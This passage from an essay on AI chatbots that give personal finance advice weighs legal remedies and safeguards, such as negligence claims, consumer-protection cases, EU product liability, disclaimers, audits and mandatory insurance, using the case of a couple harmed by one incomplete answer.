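Negligence law also restricts claims for purely financial losses. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), the House of Lords accepted that someone who gives information can owe a duty of care to a person who relies on it. But the claim failed because the bank had given its reference "without responsibility". A chatbot's disclaimer might also defeat a claim, although later British law requires such notices to be fair to consumers. American courts allow similar claims for negligent misrepresentation, with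 limits that vary by state.

Consumer-protection law mainly addresses what companies claim about their products. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. A chatbot maker that promised reliable tax planning could face a similar case. The couple's trouble came from one wrong answer, which they would probably have to connect to a misleading promise. Mills accepts that British consumer law may sometimes provide redress for harm outside the FCA's perimeter, but cites a Law Commission paper that found the law's effectiveness depends on context.

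The European Union's revised product liability directive treats software as a product and doesn't require the victim to prove negligence. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, but its recitals expressly exclude pure economic loss. The couple might have a claim if a defective assistant erased their family photographs, but not if it cost them $24,826. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI.

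### What each remedy would catch

The proposed remedies address different failures, so it helps to apply each one to the couple's sale.

| Remedy | Would it have saved their credit? | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | Probably not | Errors the user has no reason to suspect |
| Accuracy testing | Only if the test included the credit | Facts the model never asked for |
| Audit with changed facts | Yes, if it varied their insurance | Facts missing from the audit |
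| Duty to ask questions | Yes, if the model then used the answer | Facts the model collects and ignores |
| Public guidance service | Possibly, if they used it before selling | People who ask another chatbot |

Disclaimers are the cheapest remedy, but the evidence that general ones work is weak. Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010), in *Worthless Warnings?*, showed people advertisements for a fund with high past returns. People who saw the warning required by the SEC, that past performance does not guarantee future results, were as willing to invest as people who saw no warning. A blunter warning, that high returns generally don't last, reduced people's interest in the fund.

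Warnings attached to particular answers may also work better. In a 2024 experiment, Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with help from an AI system. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. This wouldn't help the couple if the model overlooked the credit, because it would then have no uncertainty about the credit to express. A developer could instead attach a fixed notice to every withdrawal plan, such as "Selling investments can end your health insurance subsidy." No published experiment seems to have tested such a notice on people making a real financial decision.

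Accuracy testing catches outdated thresholds and bad arithmetic, and regulators already encourage firms to do it. But the answer the couple received contained no false statements, so a test that checked only the tax bill would have passed it.

Audits that change the facts would catch a model that is given the couple's insurance details but doesn't use them. Testing two values of each of nine factors for 100 clients, with ten runs of each version, would take 18,000 answers, which would cost only $1,800 at 10 cents each. Choosing which facts to change is harder, because an audit built only from the nine suitability factors could leave out health insurance, as the rule itself does.

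If the couple never mentioned their insurance, a duty to ask questions would address the cause of their loss most directly. Authorised advisers already have this duty. Extending it to every chatbot would annoy many people who have simple questions and push them to disclose more than they want to, so it could apply only when a user asks how much to sell, withdraw or convert. Even then, the robo-adviser examinations suggest that someone would have to check that companies comply.

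Mills recommends that Britain develop a public-interest AI service to improve people's financial capability. A public service would have no products to sell, and it could maintain an official list of thresholds and the facts that trigger them. But public ownership wouldn't make its answers effective. In the FCA's savings experiment, people guided only by a chatbot made worse choices than those who read ordinary text. The service might do more good by publishing the list in a form that any other chatbot could use.

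None of these remedies would repay the couple. Lawmakers could require companies that offer personal finance features to carry insurance, as British advisers must. Suppose a feature had 200 million users and one in 100,000 lost $25,000 a year through its mistakes. Full compensation would cost $50 million a year, or 25 cents per user. If the rate were one in 1,000, compensation would cost $25 per user, and companies might stop offering free access. Nobody knows the true rate, so an insurer would have little basis for setting a price.

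Liability also affects which tools people can get. Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026) reports Brian Daly's view that worries about liability continue to slow the use of AI in investment management. Firms that would have to pay for a bad answer are therefore holding back, while a company whose terms cap its liability at $240 has much less reason to hold back.
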